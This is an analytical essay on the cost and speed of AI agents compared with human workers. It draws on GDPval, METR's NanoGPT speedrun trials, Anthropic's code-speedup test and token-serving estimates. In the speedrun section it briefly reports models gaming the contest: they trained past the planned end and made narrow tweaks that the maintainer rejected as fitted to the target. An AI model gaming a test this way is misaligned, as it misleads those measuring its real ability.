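Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents, from the hiring company Mercor.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kinds of work | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Origin of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models | Real freelance projects |
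| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks against a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The pass mark doesn't explain the gap in scores between GDPval and the freelance projects, since in both cases people judge whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham attribute the low freelance scores partly to the length of the projects, but in the Center for AI Safety's later results, agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and its scores were still far below GDPval's, although its tasks were designed to be hard.

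The kind of work is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks call for documents and spreadsheets, which a model can make by writing text or code. The freelance projects had to be ones evaluators could judge by eye or ear, which favored multimedia work, where models are weaker. Agents also had to use less capable substitutes for standard tools such as Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the test's Linux desktop.

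Many of the projects also have several parts that must all be good. One asks for a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the client could reject the whole set because of one poor animation.

Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. An average score from either test therefore poorly predicts how an agent will do on a particular buyer's work.

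### Acceptable work and excellent work

GDPval counts a GPT-5 output as a failure unless graders prefer it to an experienced professional's work, though many buyers would accept lower quality. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures success at three levels of quality.

The study started from the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. It turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 concrete examples and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A result rated below 7 needs editing or redoing, a 7 is just good enough to use as it is, an 8 matches an average worker's output, and a 9 is better.

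Across all models, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Mertens and colleagues didn't calculate costs, but their success rates can go into the formula for the $420 task. If the buyer accepts anything usable (at least 7), trying the model first costs $262 on average, a saving of 38%. If the buyer requires at least average quality (8), it costs $305. If the buyer accepts only superior work (9), it costs $401, a saving of 5%.

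The same adjustment increases GPT-5's estimated speed and cost advantages in GDPval. Experts rated 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or worse, or about 18% of all its outputs. A buyer who accepted the other 82% would complete the tasks about 2.2 times faster and 2.4 times cheaper with GPT-5, compared with 1.12 and 1.18 times when only the preferred outputs count.

The 27% figure is easy to misread because average workers don't always produce better-than-average work either. The raters compared each output with what they thought an average worker would produce, so the study cannot show how often real employees would have scored a 9.

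As in the freelance projects, longer tasks were not much harder for the models. The success rate at the lowest level was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. The models did worst on legal work, at 49.8%, and best on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%.

Newer models also succeed more often, with success on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rising from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% at the lowest level by 2030, and 78 to 91% at the highest. They call these projections an upper bound because they assume progress continues at its recent pace.

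### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

All the calculations so far assume that someone reviews every output. A buyer could save much of that work by reviewing only the outputs most likely to be wrong, if the agent can tell which those are. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 hospital cases with 16 AI systems. In one type of case, the agent searches a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

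Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then

reliability = c · a + (1 − c) · h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the clinician's reliability, h, is 90%. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with a target of 76% reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to the clinician and was right on about 84% of the rest, so the combined reliability was 0.704 × 84% + 0.296 × 90%, or about 86%.

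OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5 without review (72.8% compared with 72.5%), but it needed review on 39.2% of cases to meet the same target. Its stated confidence predicted its errors less well. On the half of cases where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. If a clinician's review takes the same time for both, GPT-5.4 requires about a third more human work, a much larger cost difference than their accuracy would suggest.

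Some systems gave confidence ratings that were almost useless for this purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and no threshold met the requirement unless every case was reviewed. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needed review on 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2%, but it failed the test because the margin of error extended down to 72.5%.

To meet an 85% reliability target, every system needed review on more than 90% of cases, which would leave almost no saving. This result depends heavily on the study's assumptions. To allow for chance, Chatrath and colleagues required each threshold to beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. An 85% target therefore required 90%, which is exactly how reliable they assumed the clinician to be. Sonnet 5 reached about 86% reliability with fewer than a third of cases reviewed, which is a better indication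 of what selective review can achieve. But that figure still assumes that clinicians are right 90% of the time on the cases agents find hardest, which nobody measured.

### Costs outside the tests

In all of these tests, the agent starts with a clear request and returns a single result. At work, someone first has to find out what the client or manager wants. OpenAI tried a version of GDPval with shorter requests, less than half the original length, that left out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on this version, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

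With one attempt and a review, GPT-5 saves about $54 on the average GDPval task, roughly one hour of the professional's pay. The saving disappears if GPT-5 needs fuller instructions that take a professional an hour longer to write than instructions for a human colleague.

The tests also leave out work with colleagues. OpenAI excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client. These omissions probably make the agents look better than they would in an office. But the agents are also at a disadvantage because they get only one attempt, so an evaluator has to reject a mostly good design when a client could ask for one change.

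Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect workers to delegate more individual tasks to AI and spend more of the day planning and checking. Neil Thompson, one of Mertens's co-authors, similarly warns in Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* that fitting a capable model into a workplace involves many further steps.

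The prices also leave out responsibility for mistakes. A freelancer who delivers unusable work may lose the fee and the client. A company that uses an agent pays for the failed attempt and usually deals with the damage itself. Chatrath and colleagues' method lets a buyer set a separate limit on severe failures, but their hospital results count every wrong verdict equally, whether the agent missed a kidney injury or reported one that never happened.

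OpenAI acknowledges that its savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed one in ten of these and professionals never made such mistakes, the $54 saving per task would disappear once each missed mistake cost about $30,000 on average. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that.

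## Costs on longer tasks and larger budgets

OpenAI's 2025 figure of 76 cents per GPT-5 attempt applies to tasks that take a professional about seven hours. Work of the same quality may cost less today, but buyers may also want to hand over longer tasks, which use more tokens. Whether agents are becoming cheaper relative to people depends on which effect is larger.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

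Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run models on three standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests cover advanced science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. The cost of a test is the number of tokens a model used on it multiplied by the lowest price any provider charged, so a model that needs more tokens to reach the same score counts as more expensive. They then fitted this equation:

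log(cost of the test) = b₀ + b₁ · logit(score) + b₂ · time

The logit of a score s is log(s ÷ (1 − s)), which gives extra weight to gains near the top of the scale. The coefficient b₂ measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and used more tokens. A buyer could therefore get the same task done for much less each year, but had to pay more to keep using the best model. On the science questions, scores at a constant cost improved about half as fast as the headline scores.

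The saving also depends on how good the model has to be. The cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and model design, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

Some earlier estimates were far higher. Epoch AI calculated that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That calculation used the price per token, which overstates the saving if newer models use more tokens. It also covered the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

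*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in price, even per token. Zhu matched 21,024 listed prices with a capability score estimated from public tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year (uncertainty range 10% to 59%). The listed prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Most of the saving came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker models they surpassed, so a buyer who kept the same model would have missed it.

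A 40% annual fall is a factor of 1.7, well short of five to ten. The gap is partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models at each level. The two estimates also cover different periods. All of Zhu's estimated decline came in 2025, half of it in the two months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the price data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, though the margin of error runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The estimate also depends on which tests make up the capability score. Leaving out six tests that models may have seen in training reduces the annual fall to about 29%, with a margin of error that includes no fall.

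Buyers pay for finished tasks, however, and the trend in the price per task is disputed. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper included a result on the price per task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 revision. The main estimates now range from a 38% annual fall to a 120% annual rise, depending on the method, and all are compatible with no change. The token counts all date from summer 2026, so they can't show whether a model used more or fewer tokens earlier in its life.

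Zhu also cites a 2026 report in which Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu cannot test this estimate because the per-task data in Zhu's paper include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman list as the cheapest at each level.

The cost of a fixed task almost certainly fell steeply until late 2025, since Gundlach and colleagues count both the tokens used and the price per token. It is less clear that the cost kept falling as fast in 2026. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing capacity, which is likely if current trends continue, would raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

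### What an hour of agent work costs

The falling cost of old tasks is a poor guide to the cost of longer ones. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed tracking an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a skilled human. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a human two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

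Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 to find this figure, because it can't be worked out from METR's total spending on its tests. METR lets agents keep working until their results stop improving, and sometimes long after that. The chart shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. The human line climbs steadily, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, while the models' curves climb at first and then flatten.

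Each model's curve has what Ord calls a sweet spot, the point where the hourly cost is lowest. Just past it, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by less than 10%. Further along is the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the saturation threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly level off.

At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rise quickly beyond those points. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve flattens. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the longer task costs about 25 times as much in total. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

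Half of these attempts fail, so by the break-even rule, an agent is worth trying only if it costs less than $60 an hour, half the cost of the human, even when review is free. GPT-5 costs well under that limit on 45-minute tasks and twice the limit on two-hour tasks.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord concludes there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and agents will at first be too expensive to use on the longest tasks they can do.

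Ord doubts the prices given for OpenAI's models, which look surprisingly high next to the prices for Anthropic's and xAI's. METR estimated them from the costs of an older OpenAI model, o1, and Ord suspects the true figures are several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. If GPT-5 cost a third as much, it would cost $40 an hour on two-hour tasks and would be worth trying on them. The analysis also covers few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which he would need to do to answer his question.

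The method may overstate costs for another reason. If the chart's cost axis shows the most a model may spend on any one task, that limit has to cover the hardest tasks that help to raise the horizon. Suppose a model usually spends $2 on a 90-minute task but also completes some four-hour tasks at $20 each, and those successes raise its horizon to 90 minutes. Dividing $20 by 1.5 hours gives about $13 an hour, ten times the model's usual hourly cost on 90-minute tasks.

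*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that higher spending on AI agents is a problem only when it rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. A task that takes a person eight times as long also costs eight times as much to give to a person, so an agent that spends eight times as much on it is no less competitive than before. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing longer tasks at a similar share of human cost, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. The distinction is a good one, but Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so a real rise in it would mean that agents were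 becoming more expensive relative to people.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly answers a different essay by Ord, but it also challenges this one. Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best available at release, so it can't show how much the cost of the same ability falls later. Epoch AI estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

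Epoch AI gives two reasons the fall could slow. Models may lose general ability below a certain size, however well a developer trains them. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than on other work, so the tests may exaggerate how fast useful ability is getting cheaper.

Ord expects a wait between the moment an agent can first do a task and the moment it can do so affordably, and Epoch AI's figures suggest how long it would be. If a task costs R times what a buyer can pay, and its price falls by a factor of f each year, then

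years until the task is affordable = log R ÷ log f

o3's cost of $350 an hour is 5.8 times an affordable rate of $60, so R is 5.8. Its tasks would become affordable in about 13 months if prices fall fivefold a year, or about nine months if they fall tenfold. But if the hourly cost of the newest tasks doubled every year, each year's tasks would take about four to five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Epoch AI could then be right that any given task soon becomes cheap, even as practical use fell further behind METR's trend, as Ord predicts.

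To decide whether that is happening, METR or another tester would need to publish the cost of every attempt, including failures, at the prices developers charged. The tester would have to use the same agent setup throughout and group the attempts by task length. Ord would be right about the trend if the AI cost of tasks at each new model's horizon rose faster than the cost of paying humans to do them. He thinks METR could do most of this analysis fairly easily. Repricing the same tasks a year later with the cheapest capable model would test Epoch AI's claim.

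### When a bigger budget favours the human

In many jobs, a buyer can always pay more for a slightly better result. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Agents did better than humans on small budgets but worse on large ones. METR reports the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing research papers. Both tests used models that are now old, and RE-Bench's cost comparison excludes the computing used to run experiments, which can be most of the total cost.

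Even if $1,000 spent on an agent beats $1,000 spent on a human, running the agent twice won't necessarily double the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, like a picker clearing the low branches, and a second run finds little that the first one missed. The agent's advantage therefore depends on how much agents have already worked on the problem. Earlier human work matters much less, because people find improvements both within and beyond an agent's reach.

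METR quantifies this pattern with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which the human catches up. To measure it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, METR needed to know how much improvement people and agents each produce for a given sum. Every entry must reach the same accuracy on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

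#### What people achieved for the money

METR estimates that each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of skilled work, which it values at roughly $2,500. This figure combines two estimates. The first comes from interviews with two contributors, who reported spending about 142 hours on six records that cut training time by a combined 9.8%, or around 14 hours per 1%. For the second, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known times, so METR scaled all of them up by 58%.

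The $2,500 figure may well be too low. METR's estimate leaves out the time one contributor spent thinking and talking about the contest, around 500 hours over a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this comes to about 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average the two contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the $3,000 to $4,000 that each contributor's computing cost, and the work of outside researchers whose ideas they borrowed.

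The cost of each 1% of progress was fairly steady from early 2025 on, so a single figure is reasonable. Before that it was far lower, around $200, because contributors were mostly applying techniques that other researchers had already published.

#### What the agents achieved

METR gave six AI models the 78th record, set in March 2026, which trains the contest's model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on experiments. METR then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times to rule out chance.

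The expenditure horizon is the budget B at which

agent's gain from spending B = B ÷ $2,500 per 1%

This was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agents' total gains were about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. A human would gain 4% for $10,000, or about 1.3% for $3,300 and 0.9% for $2,300.

A buyer saves nothing by running an agent to its expenditure horizon, the point at which a human would have achieved the same result for the same money. The buyer saves money by stopping earlier. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and a further 0.32% for the next $2,800. The first 1% would have cost $2,500 in human labor, so stopping there saves $2,000. The remaining 0.32% would have cost only $800 in human labor, so continuing the run cancels that saving. METR suggests switching to the human once another dollar buys more human progress than agent progress.

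#### How the result depends on the setup

Cutting the agents' wasteful experiments would barely change the expenditure horizon, because the horizon cannot exceed what a human would charge for the agent's largest gain. That limit is about $3,750 for Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain and $2,500 for GPT-5.5's 1% gain. Lower experiment costs would have a larger effect on the buyer's savings. If an agent reached 1.5% for $500 instead of thousands of dollars, the buyer would save $3,250 compared with hiring a human.

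The human estimate matters much more:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the assumed human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. At the highest human cost, its horizon exceeds the $10,000 METR was willing to spend on a run. The ranking of the two models also reverses at the lowest human cost, so the results are weak evidence about which is better. METR argues that relative results are more reliable than the dollar figures. The clearest contrast is with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no real progress at any budget.

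The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The usable gains are therefore roughly 0.9% and 0.5% respectively, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labor.

The maintainer rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the contest's target. Opus 4.8, for example, kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the required accuracy. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings that would help little with other models. But it also rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the agents' contributions.

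METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the contest. Its trials started from a record that already included some improvements by agents, which made it harder to beat than a purely human record would have been. According to an earlier METR review, four of the contest's 77 records by March 2026 were credited to an AI agent together with a human. One of those agents noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, a fault people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed what these agents cost or how often they failed, so the four records can't be used to compare their cost with that of people. METR's trials don't measure how much people gain by working with agents, and the two together may achieve more than either does alone.

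The trials also predate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an expenditure horizon of zero, while Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 in trials METR published less than a year later. Newer models may well do better, though gains will be harder to find as contributors use up the remaining ideas.

### A 52-fold gain on easier code

Results are very different on another test of the same kind of work, in which Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system without failing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic calls the model's performance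 on such tasks superhuman.

The models differ, but the starting code probably explains most of the gap between 52-fold and 1.5%. Dozens of people had spent two years improving the speedrun code before METR's agents saw it. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against expecting a similar gain in real training.

Measured in successive 1% cuts to running time, people make progress on Anthropic's code roughly 280 to 550 times faster than in the speedrun, which gives an idea of how much easier that code is to improve. Making a program four times as fast is equivalent to about 138 such cuts. A person who does this in four to eight hours makes the equivalent of 17 to 34 cuts an hour, while each cut in the speedrun takes about 16 hours.

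The same conversion makes the model's lead over people look smaller. A 52-fold speed-up takes about 393 cuts. A person who kept up the initial pace would make them in 11 to 23 hours, at a cost of $1,700 to $3,400. That is close to the $3,300 of human labor that Opus 4.8's gain was worth at its expenditure horizon. The true cost is probably higher, because people would slow down after the easy improvements, and some might never reach 52-fold. Still, much of the difference between the two tests could disappear if both measured the human labor that the agent's work replaces.

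Progress on the speedrun slowed quickly as spending on labor rose. METR estimates that the first $50,000 of human labor made training about 14 times as fast, and that the next $200,000 sped it up by a further factor of only about 2.3. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up up to March 2026 to changes that needed little or moderate originality. Agents are well suited to early work of this kind because much of it consists of applying published techniques and measuring the result.

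All the models in Anthropic's test start from the same code, so an easy starting point cannot explain why newer models do better than older ones. Counted in 1% cuts, progress rose from about 109 for Opus 4 to 393 for Mythos Preview, a 3.6-fold increase in under a year. That is a large improvement, but far smaller than the 17-fold increase you get by comparing three with 52.

The test also doesn't show whether people would overtake the model on a larger budget, as they did in RE-Bench. Anthropic gives only one data point for human performance and no cost for the model's work. A better comparison would start the same agent from code at several stages of improvement, with a known human cost for each further gain. METR tried something similar by starting agents from a 2024 speedrun record that took about five minutes. One agent, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements",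 and METR excluded those runs because the models had probably learned the later records in training.

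## How fast one instance works and how many can run at once

A company's chips limit how many instances of a model it can run at once. The combined output depends on the number of instances and how fast each one works, but running more instances on the same chips slows each of them down. For OpenAI's chips in 2025, estimates of how many human workers this output equals range from about 100,000 to 80 million.

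### Tokens per second

At standard prices, most frontier models write between 30 and 70 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes about 2,250 words a minute. People type around 52 words a minute and read around 238. Epoch AI estimates that they think at about 380 words a minute.

| | Tokens per second | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 1.2 | |
| Person reading | 5 | |
| Person thinking | 8 | |
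| GPT-5.5 | 30–35 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40–45 | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50–60 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–71 | Autumn 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast service | up to 300 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast service | up to 750 | August 2026 |

The May figures are spot checks by Epoch AI, and the Opus 5 figure comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Measured speeds vary a good deal even for one model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed 45 to 49 tokens per second for that model in November 2026, depending on its settings. Artificial Analysis had measured 54 in September, and another of its pages gives 71. The Ultrafast figures are maximums that OpenAI announced.

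A model at 50 tokens per second writes 43 times as fast as a person types, but only about six times as fast as a person thinks. Amodei's description of models working ten to a hundred times as fast as people therefore fits typing better than problem-solving. Models have a larger speed advantage in reading than in writing, because they process a whole document in parallel but write their answers one token at a time.

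Lighter models are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists 222 tokens per second for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 358 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Larger models respond more slowly because they need more calculation and move more data (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). Buyers who needed fast responses have therefore often had to accept a weaker model.

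### Why the work takes longer than the writing

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they begin an answer, and users have to wait while they do. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis ran it at each setting on a collection of professional, scientific and coding tasks:

| Effort | Score | Tokens per second | Wait before the answer starts | Time per task |
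|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes |
| High | 55 | 48 | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes |

The model writes at nearly the same speed at every effort setting, but the time per task rises sixfold across them. Moving from medium to maximum effort adds five points to the score and almost triples the time. If the model reasons throughout the 200-second wait before its answer begins, it writes about 9,000 tokens, or 6,800 words, in that time. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would need about 18 minutes for the same number of words.

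Agents also spend time on steps that a faster model cannot speed up. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) lists tool calls and communication with outside systems among the delays that output speed does not include. In METR's speedrun trials, the 40 repeat runs needed to check one improvement take nearly an hour on a single server, whichever model proposed the change.

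AI models are also slow at operating ordinary computer programs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, OpenAI estimates from simulated response times that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeds on 72.6% of tasks and Sol on 65.7%. OpenAI has also sped up the software through which its models control a computer, so part of the speedup in practice comes from that software rather than the model.

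Amdahl's formula gives the effect of faster token generation on the time a whole job takes. If an agent spends half its time generating tokens and half waiting for tests, a model that generates tokens 14 times as fast finishes the job only 1.9 times as fast. The gain is larger when generation takes up most of the time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI expects researchers who used to leave experiments running overnight to complete several rounds in a working day. OpenAI also uses Ultrafast mode to diagnose faults in its own systems, though engineers still decide which fixes to deploy.

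### Sharing a chip

Chips must load the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to produce each token. One load can serve many users, so providers process requests in batches. Each extra user adds calculations and another stored conversation to read, which slows token generation for everyone in the batch.

In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The time in milliseconds to serve the whole batch is

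time = the larger of 1.5 · B and 869 + 0.5 · B

The term 1.5 · B is the time for calculations. The 869 is almost entirely the time to load 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, once per token, and 0.5 · B is the time to read the users' stored conversations. The rack can calculate and load data simultaneously, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Adding users raises total output until there are about 870, after which total output stays the same and each user gets a smaller share.

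Real racks fall well short of these speeds. From 111 experiments, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of five milliseconds per token. Adding these corrections to the formula gives roughly:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 |
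| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that a rack giving every user at least 35 tokens per second can produce 400,000 tokens per second in total. This estimate assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 raises total output 3.4-fold but cuts each user's speed by about two thirds, from 105 tokens per second to 36. A provider that promises the faster speed therefore needs 3.4 times as much hardware per token. Agents make this tradeoff worse because they work with long documents and histories. In Epoch AI's uncorrected formula, the number of users beyond which total output stops rising falls from about 870 to 130 when each request contains 25,000 tokens.

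### What faster service costs

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at several speeds. The table shows prices per million tokens for requests of ordinary length. The Ultrafast price comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), and the others come from CloudZero.

| Service | Input | Output | Speed compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $10 | $50 | 1 |
| Fast | $20 | $100 | up to 2.5 times |
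| Ultrafast | $60 | $300 | up to 6 times |

Work that can wait costs half the standard price. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's standard price as $8 for input and $40 for output.

An instance of GPT-6 Astra that writes 50 tokens per second without pause produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, which cost $9 at the standard output price. Ultrafast could produce them in ten minutes for $54. If a professional who costs $150 an hour would otherwise have to wait, the 50 minutes saved are worth $125, more than the extra $45. If nobody is waiting, $54 would pay for six standard instances for an hour, which would produce six times as many tokens.

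The fastest services are poorly suited to bulk work. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running large data-processing jobs in Fast mode. If the service is under strain and a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move some requests to standard processing. Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol needs hardware from the chip company Cerebras, which puts calculation and memory on a single wafer-sized processor to reduce data movement.

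### Seven million digital workers

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that OpenAI's models can already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI produces in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ calculations a day after allowing for idle capacity. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 and 600 billion calculations per token, which gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's message volume of about four billion a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for outside developers brings it to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

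Epoch AI compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported processing. Google's count probably includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write, so the match is weaker than it looks. If the models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they would have written only about four trillion a day.

A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by about 80 million workers. But a model may need more or fewer tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a human an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million workers.

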